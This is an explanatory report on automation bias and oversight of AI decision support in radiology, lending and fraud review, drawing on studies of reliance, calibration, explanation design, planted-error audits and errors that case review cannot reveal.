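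AI software can also shift reviewers' attention in ways that usually help. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists spent more time on the areas AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that, across 150 examinations, they were also more accurate on average with AI support. This shift in attention would be harmful when the cancer is in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

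### How much experience helps

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that experience gives some protection against wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

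| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the Johns Hopkins X-ray trial, the gap in performance between right and wrong advice overstates the harm done by wrong advice, and there are no unaided grades for comparison. The difference between the three experience groups when the advice was wrong is more informative, since they did about equally well when it was right.

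Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a similar pattern with a real product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. For spots that the software wrongly marked, radiologists in training were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times. But the software also helped the trainees find more of the real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

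But long experience did not save the Nottingham readers from the software's misses. Experience seems to help more with false alarms.

### Why a miss is harder to catch than a false alarm

A false alarm gives the expert a place to look. For example, a radiologist can zoom in on the area the software marked and recognise a harmless calcium deposit. When the software misses a tumour, there is no mark to check, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan without its help.

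*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of correction. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. They could see the first reader's marks and had the final say. The first reader was either a commercial AI product or one of five other radiologists. The study counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 pairs of readings.

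| | After first reading | After second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (of 368) | 52 | 45 |
| False alarms (of 1,392) | 394 | 256 |

Second readers removed 193 of the 394 false alarms but added 55 new ones. They found only 20 of the 52 missed cancers and dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, so the number of missed cancers fell by only seven. They corrected a smaller share of the missed cancers than of the false alarms partly because a cancer that one reader has missed is likely to be hard to see, with or without a mark.

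Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses, which can look a lot like cancer.

Checking for misses also takes a lot of time. Suppose that eight of 1,000 women have cancer, and the software marks the scans of seven of them and of 60 healthy women. A radiologist could check those 67 scans in about 38 minutes, at 34 seconds each. The remaining cancer is among the other 933 scans, and reading all of them would take about six and a half hours at 25 seconds each, the Nottingham readers' median for scans without marks.

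Radiologists may also worry about the wrong kind of error. Many radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues assumed that the company had tuned its software to miss very few aneurysms. They saw their job as rejecting false alarms and showed little concern about what the software might have missed.

### Rare errors and falling effort

People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In an experiment reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School notes in a Diagnostic Imaging article (2025) that radiologists also miss disease more often as it becomes rarer. In the example above, about 0.1% of the unmarked scans show cancer, compared with 0.8% of all scans, and a better model would leave even fewer cancers among the unmarked scans.

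A better model also gives experts less reason to make an effort. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile only when

e·L > c

Suppose a wrong decision is ten times as bad as having to check one, and checking catches every error. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than 10% of the time. An expert will check a model that is wrong 15% of the time, and every final decision will be right. The same expert won't check a model that is wrong 5% of the time, so 5% of final decisions will be wrong, even though this model is more accurate.

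In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a fuller version of this argument, in which the chance of error varies from case to case, and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which Dell'Acqua could check against the applicants' test results. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had AI advice they knew to be right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time.

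Recruiters with the 75% model spent more time on each application than those with the 85% model, and scored higher on a ten-point measure that combined their decisions with their stated confidence. The advantage was smaller, and not statistically significant, when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with perfect advice did best, so the experiment doesn't justify buying a bad model. The danger is greatest when a model is good enough that people stop checking it but still makes mistakes they could have caught.

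A radiologist has stronger reasons to stay alert than a freelancer working for a bonus of up to $20. But checking takes effort from the radiologist, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed cancer.

### Committing to an answer first

A common proposal is to have experts record their own judgement before they see the advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the Milan researchers who altered the AI's mammogram advice recommend this. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that radiologists in the MASAI trial did something similar, reading each scan without the software's marks before turning them on.

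*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test with specialists. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, for which the reference standard is most reliable.

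| Radiologists' accuracy | Advice shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Committing to an answer first seems to have made the radiologists better at resisting wrong advice and worse at using right advice, though with so few people both differences could be chance. If the differences are real, a gain of 4 points on wrong advice and a loss of 2 on right advice would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

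The radiologists who committed to an answer first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The extra step added little time, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. But a hospital that pays for the software would presumably want its radiologists to change their answers more often.

In Milan, by contrast, radiologists who had already given their own opinion still switched to the wrong advice about a third of the time, almost as often as they followed it when they saw it first. This is possibly because the altered advice differed by only one category and so was easy to accept. Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which also had mixed results. One found less reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

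In a more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, and varied whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own answers. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. GPT-4 did well on these cases by itself, so the trial is better evidence of the drawback of answering first than of its benefit when the advice is wrong.

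Physicians in the trial's second group pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A second opinion is worth less if it partly repeats the first, so the software should analyse the case before it receives the expert's answer.

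Even if recording the first judgement doesn't improve decisions, it also lets a hospital compare that judgement with the final decision and the eventual outcome, and so measure how often each radiologist abandons a correct answer after seeing the software's advice.

### Delaying the advice

Software can also make experts wait for advice or ask for it, without requiring them to write down an answer first. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such delays improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but made decisions slower. Most of this research has studied lay people.

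For a radiologist who takes 25 seconds per mammogram, a ten-second wait would add 40% to the reading time, or nearly three hours per 1,000 mammograms, and the radiologist might just wait for the marks to appear. An underwriter who spends an hour on a loan would barely notice the delay, so this procedure suits slow decisions better than fast ones.

### Asking for a reason

Underwriters must record a reason each time they override the AI's decision, which helps the bank judge the override later but also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If experts are too ready to accept wrong advice, this requirement could make the problem worse.

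The evidence on review procedure is indirect. In the slider trial, suppliers that found overrides easier to justify departed further from the model's credit lines, and their late payments fell by more. The radiologists interviewed by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, described pressure to accept the AI's findings. One said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify rejecting it. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to order further tests on a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

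A better rule might be to ask experts for a reason whenever they change their minds after seeing the advice. Radiology residents gave such reasons in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026). When they changed a grade, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. If residents report their reasons accurately, a supervisor could use them to tell whether a resident had looked at the scan again or just deferred to the AI.

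Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). Users would have to feel accountable for accepting the advice too, or this approach would have the same drawback as the override form.

### Adding a second reader

A second reader can catch errors that both the first reader and the software made, but probably catches fewer after seeing their decisions. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers could see the first reader's marks, and they missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

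The researchers randomly chose whether to tell second readers that the first reader's marks came from an AI. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of the AI's readings when they were told, and in 13.6% when they weren't. Such a label costs almost nothing to add. Second readers also had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a mistake came from the AI instead of a radiologist, though that may be because some of the AI's false alarms were easy to recognise.

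When readers disagree, arbitration takes more expert time. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing the second radiologist with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 38%, although the total number of readings fell, according to Sossavi and colleagues. They also cite evidence that panels gave the AI's warnings less weight than radiologists' warnings in consensus discussions.

Arbitration has a more basic limit. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a 2026 study of eye scans, points out that arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers don't make the same one. If a radiologist passes a scan because the software found nothing, there is no disagreement to settle. Arbitration works best when the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result.

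### Planting known errors

None of these procedures measures how many errors an organisation's experts miss. The organisation can measure this by inserting cases with known answers and wrong advice into the normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds stored images of weapons and other threats to the X-rays of roughly 1% to 4% of bags, shows the screener at once whether they caught the threat, and records the result.

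A hospital could plant an error by taking an old mammogram that showed cancer and removing the software's mark. A merchant could plant one by giving a past fraud a low score. The system would have to intercept the expert's decision before it affected a real patient or customer. Planted errors might also keep experts alert, because experts would see errors more often and learn from them quickly.

The main drawback is time, since planting errors in 1% of cases adds about 1% to the work. Individual results are also imprecise. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would see 50 planted errors at that rate. If they caught 20, their true catch rate could be from about 26% to 54%. Pooling results from ten radiologists would give a useful figure for the department, but 50 errors per person are too few to rank individuals.

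Hall reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the Nottingham study, recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on local scans, partly because software updates can change its performance. Such tests would show how many cancers the AI misses but, unlike planting errors, would not show how many of those the radiologists would catch.

Organisations also need to count how often experts reject correct advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, they rejected about two correct recommendations for every wrong one.

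Researchers can plant errors in a system's advice to measure separately whether people notice wrong advice and whether they act on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study outside lending, fraud and radiology, used this method with 12 people who had teaching experience. They rated videos on a five-point scale, then saw scores and reasons from a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They said how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced 26 of the system's scores with wrong ones. They warned the raters that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

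The raters flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They flagged more of the errors when the score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%), and more when it was off by four points (55%) than by two (29%). If the decisions had been yes-or-no, rejecting all flagged advice would have improved accuracy only if the system were wrong more than about 19% of the time.

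The raters changed their own ratings for only 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. Their reluctance was mostly harmless with the planted errors, because they had already given their own answers, and leaving those unchanged kept the wrong score out even when they hadn't noticed the error. With the correct scores, it meant they sometimes missed a chance to improve. In a system like the Zhejiang lender's, where the model's terms stand unless the officer changes them, doing nothing would have let every planted error through, including the 44% that the raters noticed.

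## Whether explanations improve calibration

An expert can limit the damage from a model's mistake without spotting it. A radiologist who doubts a decision can order another test or ask a colleague to look at the scan. This works only if experts tend to doubt the decisions that are wrong, and an overconfident expert will ask for help too rarely. Explanations could in principle make experts' confidence more accurate even without reducing errors, but there is little sign so far that they do, partly because few trials with experts have measured calibration.

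### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" in three senses. A fraud model is calibrated if about 20% of the payments it gives a 20% chance of fraud are fraudulent. An analyst is calibrated if they are right in about 80% of the decisions they call 80% certain. In papers on "trust calibration", the term usually refers to whether people follow advice more when it is right than when it is wrong, which is also called appropriate reliance.

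An analyst may ignore a model's probabilities even when they are perfectly accurate, and may reject nearly all good advice yet still have a realistic idea of how often their own decisions are wrong.

### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort decisions into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps:

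ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of decisions in group k and N is the total. The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Suppose an expert states the same confidence in every decision, and explanations raise both confidence and accuracy.

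| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Right decisions | 65% | 68% |
| Wrong decisions | 35% | 32% |
| ECE | 15 points | 22 points |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.266 |

With explanations, the expert makes fewer errors but is more overconfident, and the Brier score is worse overall. If the hospital asks for a second opinion whenever confidence is below 85%, a colleague will check every decision made without explanations. No decision made with explanations will be checked, so all 32 errors in every 100 of them will go uncorrected.

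A low ECE isn't enough either. An expert who is right 65% of the time and always says "65%" has an ECE of zero, but a manager can't tell from those ratings which decisions to check. Another expert says "90%" for half the cases and is right in 80% of them, and says "60%" for the other half and is right in 50%. This expert has an ECE of 10 points but a better Brier score (0.215 against 0.228), and a manager would know to check the cases rated 60%.

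Researchers often apply these measures to models. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, for example, uses both, with ten confidence groups for ECE. Studies that apply them to the experts who use the models are much harder to find.

### Scoring reliance

Two rates describe how experts respond when they disagree with a model. The first is how often they accept correct advice after getting a case wrong. The second is how often they reject wrong advice after getting a case right. Measuring either rate requires experts to answer before they see the advice. The rates R and W used earlier include cases where the expert and the model already agreed, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

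Someone who switched to the model's answer in a random 30% of disagreements would accept 30% of right advice and reject 70% of wrong advice. Those rates add up to 100%, so only a higher total shows that a person can tell good advice from bad.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that studies still use differing concepts and measures of reliance.

The results also depend on the reference standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with AI help. They appeared to accept wrong advice in 15.6% of cases, but this fell to 7.8% when the researchers replaced the original labels with an independent radiologist standard. On three images, people had agreed with a model finding that the original labels wrongly counted as an error. Under the new standard, all remaining over-reliance involved disease that the model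 had missed.

### Eight radiologists and prostate scans

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides enough detail to calculate both rates for specialists. The study tested advice and performance feedback, but not explanations. The model outlined any suspected tumour whenever it predicted cancer, so no group saw a cancer prediction without an outline.

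Eight radiologists diagnosed 75 prostate MRI scans on their own, then saw the model's advice and could change their answers. At least 30 days later, after seeing figures on their own accuracy and the model's, they read 100 scans with the advice visible from the start. Fifty scans appeared in both rounds. Biopsy results were the reference standard.

In the first round, the radiologists disagreed with the model 181 times. The model was right in 109 of these cases, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of them (27%). It was wrong in the other 72, and they kept their own answer in 64 of them (89%). They ended up right in 93 cases, compared with 72 if they had never switched and 109 if they had always switched. They rejected bad advice much more reliably than they followed good advice, which is automation neglect.

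The radiologists also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the 50 shared scans, their confidence averaged 3.34 without AI and 3.43 in the second round, a small but statistically significant increase. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.7%, which could be due to chance. We can't tell whether their calibration got better or worse, because a rating such as "highly certain" doesn't correspond to a particular percentage.

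*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a larger study, reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate radiologists | 27% | 89% |
| Physicians with a language model | 64% | 65% |
| Its advice had no supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
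| Its advice had a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

With a supporting citation, physicians accepted much more of the right advice, but they also accepted 65% of the wrong advice, up from 8%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrank from 26 points to 12, so the citations seem to have made physicians more trusting and worse at telling right advice from wrong. Answers with and without supporting citations probably also differed in other ways, such as plausibility, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

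### Confidence with advice and with explanations

Advice without an explanation may still improve experts' calibration. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) plotted calibration curves for 11 consultant radiologists in London. The radiologists looked at MRI scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether the dye would reveal active tumour. Each read 100 cases alone, then again in the same week with a model's prediction.

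| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Confidence when right (out of 10) | 7.09 | 7.61 |
| Confidence when wrong | 6.39 | 6.12 |
| Extra accuracy for each extra point of confidence | 5.1 points | 10.5 points |

Ruffle and colleagues treat each point on the scale as 10 percentage points, so the last row would be 10 if calibration were perfect. The radiologists came close to 10 with the model's help.

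A likely reason is that agreement with the model is a sign that the reviewer is right. In the prostate study, radiologists were right in 73% of cases when they agreed with the model and kept their answer, but in only 51% when they initially disagreed with it. A radiologist could therefore become better calibrated just by being more confident when the model agreed, without knowing the model's reasons.

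But the London radiologists always read the scans alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which radiology residents gave reasons for changing their mammogram grades, has the same problem because no residents read the scans a second time without AI for comparison. The residents' confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, rising far more often than it fell, while their grade changed in only 9.7%.

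The studies that tested explanations separately mostly involved lay people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps, giving an answer and rating their confidence from 1 to 5 at each step.

| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
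| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Everyone saw the explanation last, in the third step, so their confidence might have risen then anyway.

Larger experiments found no such effect. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), with about 300 people, AI advice raised confidence slightly and explanations had no measurable further effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.70 out of 7 when people saw explanations of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 both when they saw explanations of its uncertainty and when they saw no explanation. People were more confident when the AI expressed high certainty, whichever explanation they saw.

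An experiment with simulated readers suggests the opposite, though less clearly than its abstract implies. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. They conclude that written explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and that placebo text did the same. But in their first test, adding an explanation to the SHAP values and performance figures raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be chance. The result is a reason to include placebo text in trials with people, whose confidence may respond differently.

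### Do people like the explanations that help them?

Asking experts which explanation they trust is much cheaper than running a trial. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca et al., 2020) tested whether the two methods give the same answer. People recruited online judged from photographs whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content. A simulated AI advised them, and 65 of the participants saw two types of explanation: a list of the main ingredients and a set of similar plates.

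| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Right answers when advice was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when advice was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred the ingredient list, but they were 15 points less accurate with it when the advice was wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The preference depended on the task. In a separate test, where participants had to guess what the AI would decide, most preferred the similar plates.

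In this experiment, people who saw either type of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice, and they were more accurate (74% against 68%). Someone relying on trust ratings would therefore have been right to include an explanation, but would have chosen the type that was worse at exposing errors.

More recent evidence is just as mixed. When Cohen and colleagues switched from puzzles to questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, written explanations from ChatGPT-5 got the highest ratings and produced the best decisions. In the merchant's second fraud trial, analysts felt better informed with explanations but decided no better. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews in which radiologists asked for heatmaps and one said a heatmap "helps boost my confidence". So a hospital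 can't assume much from such interviews, because higher confidence is an improvement only when the decision is correct.

### Showing uncertainty or showing reasons

The radiologists in those interviews also wanted to see the AI's confidence in each finding, and some in the prostate study asked for a probability of cancer. A probability is a more direct guide to when to doubt the model than a list of factors is.

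*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is the best-known early comparison. In the study, 72 online workers used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Some workers also saw how often the model was right about similar people, such as "8 times out of 10", and they chose its prediction more often when this figure was high.

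The workers' reliance on the model therefore became better calibrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. They usually struggled with the same cases the model was unsure about, and on average they did worse than the model at every level of its confidence, so they had nothing better to replace a prediction they doubted. An expert with private information about a borrower might have benefited more from the same display.

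Nine other workers saw a chart of Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) instead of the model's confidence. They relied on the model about equally whether it was sure or unsure, and were no more accurate. They could have inferred the model's uncertainty by adding up the bars, because the factors for and against a high income nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. The researchers suspect that they just checked whether the biggest factor looked sensible. That factor was often marital status, which looks sensible whether or not the model is confident. Because only nine people saw the chart, this experiment is weak evidence that explanations don't help.

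Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and two kinds of task, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right 60% of the time.

| | Puzzles: right advice followed | Puzzles: wrong advice corrected | LSAT: right advice followed | LSAT: wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

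On the puzzles, probabilities seemed to help people catch errors more than explanations did, but the differences could be due to chance. The two groups also saw different mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from another model.

The LSAT result is stronger because every group got its advice from ChatGPT-5. People with written explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for those with probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also outscored the AI itself. People can check a written argument about a logic question line by line against the question, which is much harder to do with a pattern of shapes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's stated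 confidence was a weak predictor of when people switched. Explanations of loan decisions may be easier to check, like those for LSAT questions, and explanations of scans harder, like those for the shape puzzles, but none of these studies tested loan decisions.

Evidence from medical experts is weaker. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed breast ultrasound images to 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. When clinicians saw a model probability below 90%, they trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability, which is roughly what a designer would want.

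The abstract also reports that high probabilities led to over-reliance and lower accuracy, but the published figures can't support this. In the table, a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high probabilities is significant (p = 0.020), while an 8.7-point fall with low ones is not (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, yet the two were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Two entries in the table were probably swapped, and it isn't clear whether high or low probabilities went with the larger fall.

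Designers can also combine the two approaches by explaining why the model is unsure. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model's predictions and uncertainty scores, and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence mostly moved in the right direction. The result is promising, but the sample is very small.

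All of these displays depend on the model's calibration. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three general-purpose models were overconfident and gave almost the same confidence for every case, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a dermatologist would miss many of the hard ones. The brain tumour model was even worse calibrated, with a confidence of 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong, slightly above its average when it was right.

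An accurate probability may not produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people did better when the AI's confidence was overstated. The exaggeration could help people who neglect good advice, as the prostate radiologists did, by pushing them towards it. It would lead to worse decisions by people who already follow the model too readily, and experts who noticed it would have good reason to stop believing the probabilities.

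### What a lending or fraud trial would have to record

None of these studies tested loan officers or fraud analysts, so it is unknown whether explanations improve their calibration. The income predictions in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues look a little like credit decisions, but online workers made them. In the merchant's second trial, the researchers recorded how often analysts felt sure, but judging calibration also requires knowing how often the analysts in each arm were right when they felt sure and when they didn't.

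Researchers could fill this gap with a trial that has reviewers estimate a probability twice in each case, once before the advice and once after. They would also have to record the model's probability and the final decision. They could then calculate the ECE, the Brier score and both reliance rates for the advice-only, explanation and placebo arms. Giving the first estimate might change how reviewers use the advice, so an additional group should give an estimate only after seeing it.

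The trial should ask analysts for the chance of fraud, or of default, rather than how confident they are in their decision. At the merchant's estimated costs ($300 for approving a fraudulent $100 payment, $80 for declining a genuine one), analysts should decline any payment with more than a 21% chance of fraud (80 ÷ 380). An analyst who thinks a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent should therefore decline it, even though it is probably genuine. If asked "How confident are you in your decision?", this analyst could reasonably answer 30%, meaning the chance that the payment is fraudulent, or 95%, meaning the chance that declining it is the right choice.

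The trial also needs outcomes for cases that a company normally refuses, because its past records don't include them. The company could approve a small random sample of these cases and accept the losses.

Small trials make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated analyst made 500 decisions, spread evenly over ten confidence groups, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 4 percentage points. Researchers should compare each arm's ECE with this chance level, or use fewer groups. Fraud is an easier place to start than lending because outcomes are known much sooner.

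## Errors that case-by-case review cannot reveal

Some of a model's mistakes are in cases that nobody reviews. A fraud analyst could judge every payment on the screen correctly and still know nothing about the payments that never appear there. Other mistakes show up only when someone compares hundreds or thousands of decisions, so reviewing each case more carefully won't find them.

### Cases that nobody reviews

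The merchant in the fraud trials automatically approved 82,100 of every 100,000 payments. If 0.5% of those are fraudulent, there are about 410 frauds that no analyst sees.

The score sends about 14,700 payments to the analysts, roughly 2,200 of them fraudulent. If the analysts catch half of these, as they did in the second trial, they approve about 1,100 fraudulent payments. The 410 frauds they never see would then make up about a quarter of all the fraud that gets through, but none would count as analyst errors.

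The merchant learns about most of these frauds later, from chargebacks. But chargebacks don't show whether an analyst would have stopped them. They also provide no information about the 3,200 payments that the system declined automatically, some of which came from genuine customers.

### Refusals that leave no outcome

Refused borrowers leave no repayment record, so an overcautious model can look good. The hypothetical lenders below each get the same 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay. Each lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default.

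| | Cautious model | Less cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 750 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 30 (5%) | 45 (6%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 230 | 95 |
| Profit | $45,000 | $52,500 |

The cautious lender has the lower default rate but earns $7,500 less. If it has never tried another lending policy, it will find no reason in its records to suspect a problem.

Reviewing refused credit applications one by one does little to reveal that a model overestimates a group's risk. If the model puts bakers' risk of default at 30% and only 10% of them would default, most of those refusals are mistakes. No single file shows this, because refusing an applicant with a 30% risk looks sensible whether or not they would have repaid. Retraining may not fix the error, because the next model learns only from borrowers the lender approved.

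### Small differences between groups

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from one group and 67% of equally qualified applicants from another. An officer who reads one refused application from the second group sees a plausible refusal but can't see the difference in approval rates. Detecting that difference takes about 3,760 applications from each group, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for trials. An officer who decided 20 applications a day, split evenly between the groups, would have to tally the outcomes for each group for about a year and a half.

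Groups are rarely the same size. If the second group makes up a tenth of applicants, the lender needs about 21,300 applications in total.

Approval rates can also understate the problem, as in this invented example with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 670 |
| Approved, then defaulted | 35 | 34 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 60 | 120 |

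The lender sees only the first two rows, which show a small gap in approvals and almost equal default rates. But a good borrower in group B is about twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender cannot see most of this unfairness because it does not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the cases, or in what the model's inputs mean, after the model is trained. It can happen when fraudsters change their methods, a recession changes who defaults, or a hospital buys a new scanner.

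If an analyst reviews 200 payments a day and 15% are usually fraudulent, an average day has 30 frauds, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 20 to 40. If the fraud rate rises to 18%, the average becomes 36, and no single day looks unusual. Over 20 working days, the total rises from about 600 to 720, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

Drift can reduce the fraud in the analyst's queue while increasing the merchant's losses. If fraudsters discover what kind of order gets a low score, their payments fall in the range that the system approves automatically, and the analyst doesn't see them.

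### Errors that model and expert share

An expert's agreement with a model is weaker evidence that the model is right if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their misses were unrelated, 2% of cancers would be missed by both. But if the radiologist overlooks 60% of the cancers the model misses, about the share that second readers overlooked in the double-reading study described earlier, 6% would be missed by both.

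Training can give a model the same blind spots as the experts who review it. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) note in *RoentMod* that developers often train chest X-ray models on labels taken from written reports. If radiologists have tended to overlook small nodules behind the heart, a model trained on their reports learns to overlook them too. A reviewing radiologist with the same blind spot will agree with the model, and so may an expert panel used as the reference standard.

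### Do explanations expose bias?

An explanation of the model's decision could in principle reveal some of these errors. If a loan officer can see from one file that the model penalises women, the officer does not need to compare thousands of applications to find the bias.

Chan's experiment with $10,000 loans tested what people do with such an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the model put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the model and fund one loan, or override it and fund both.

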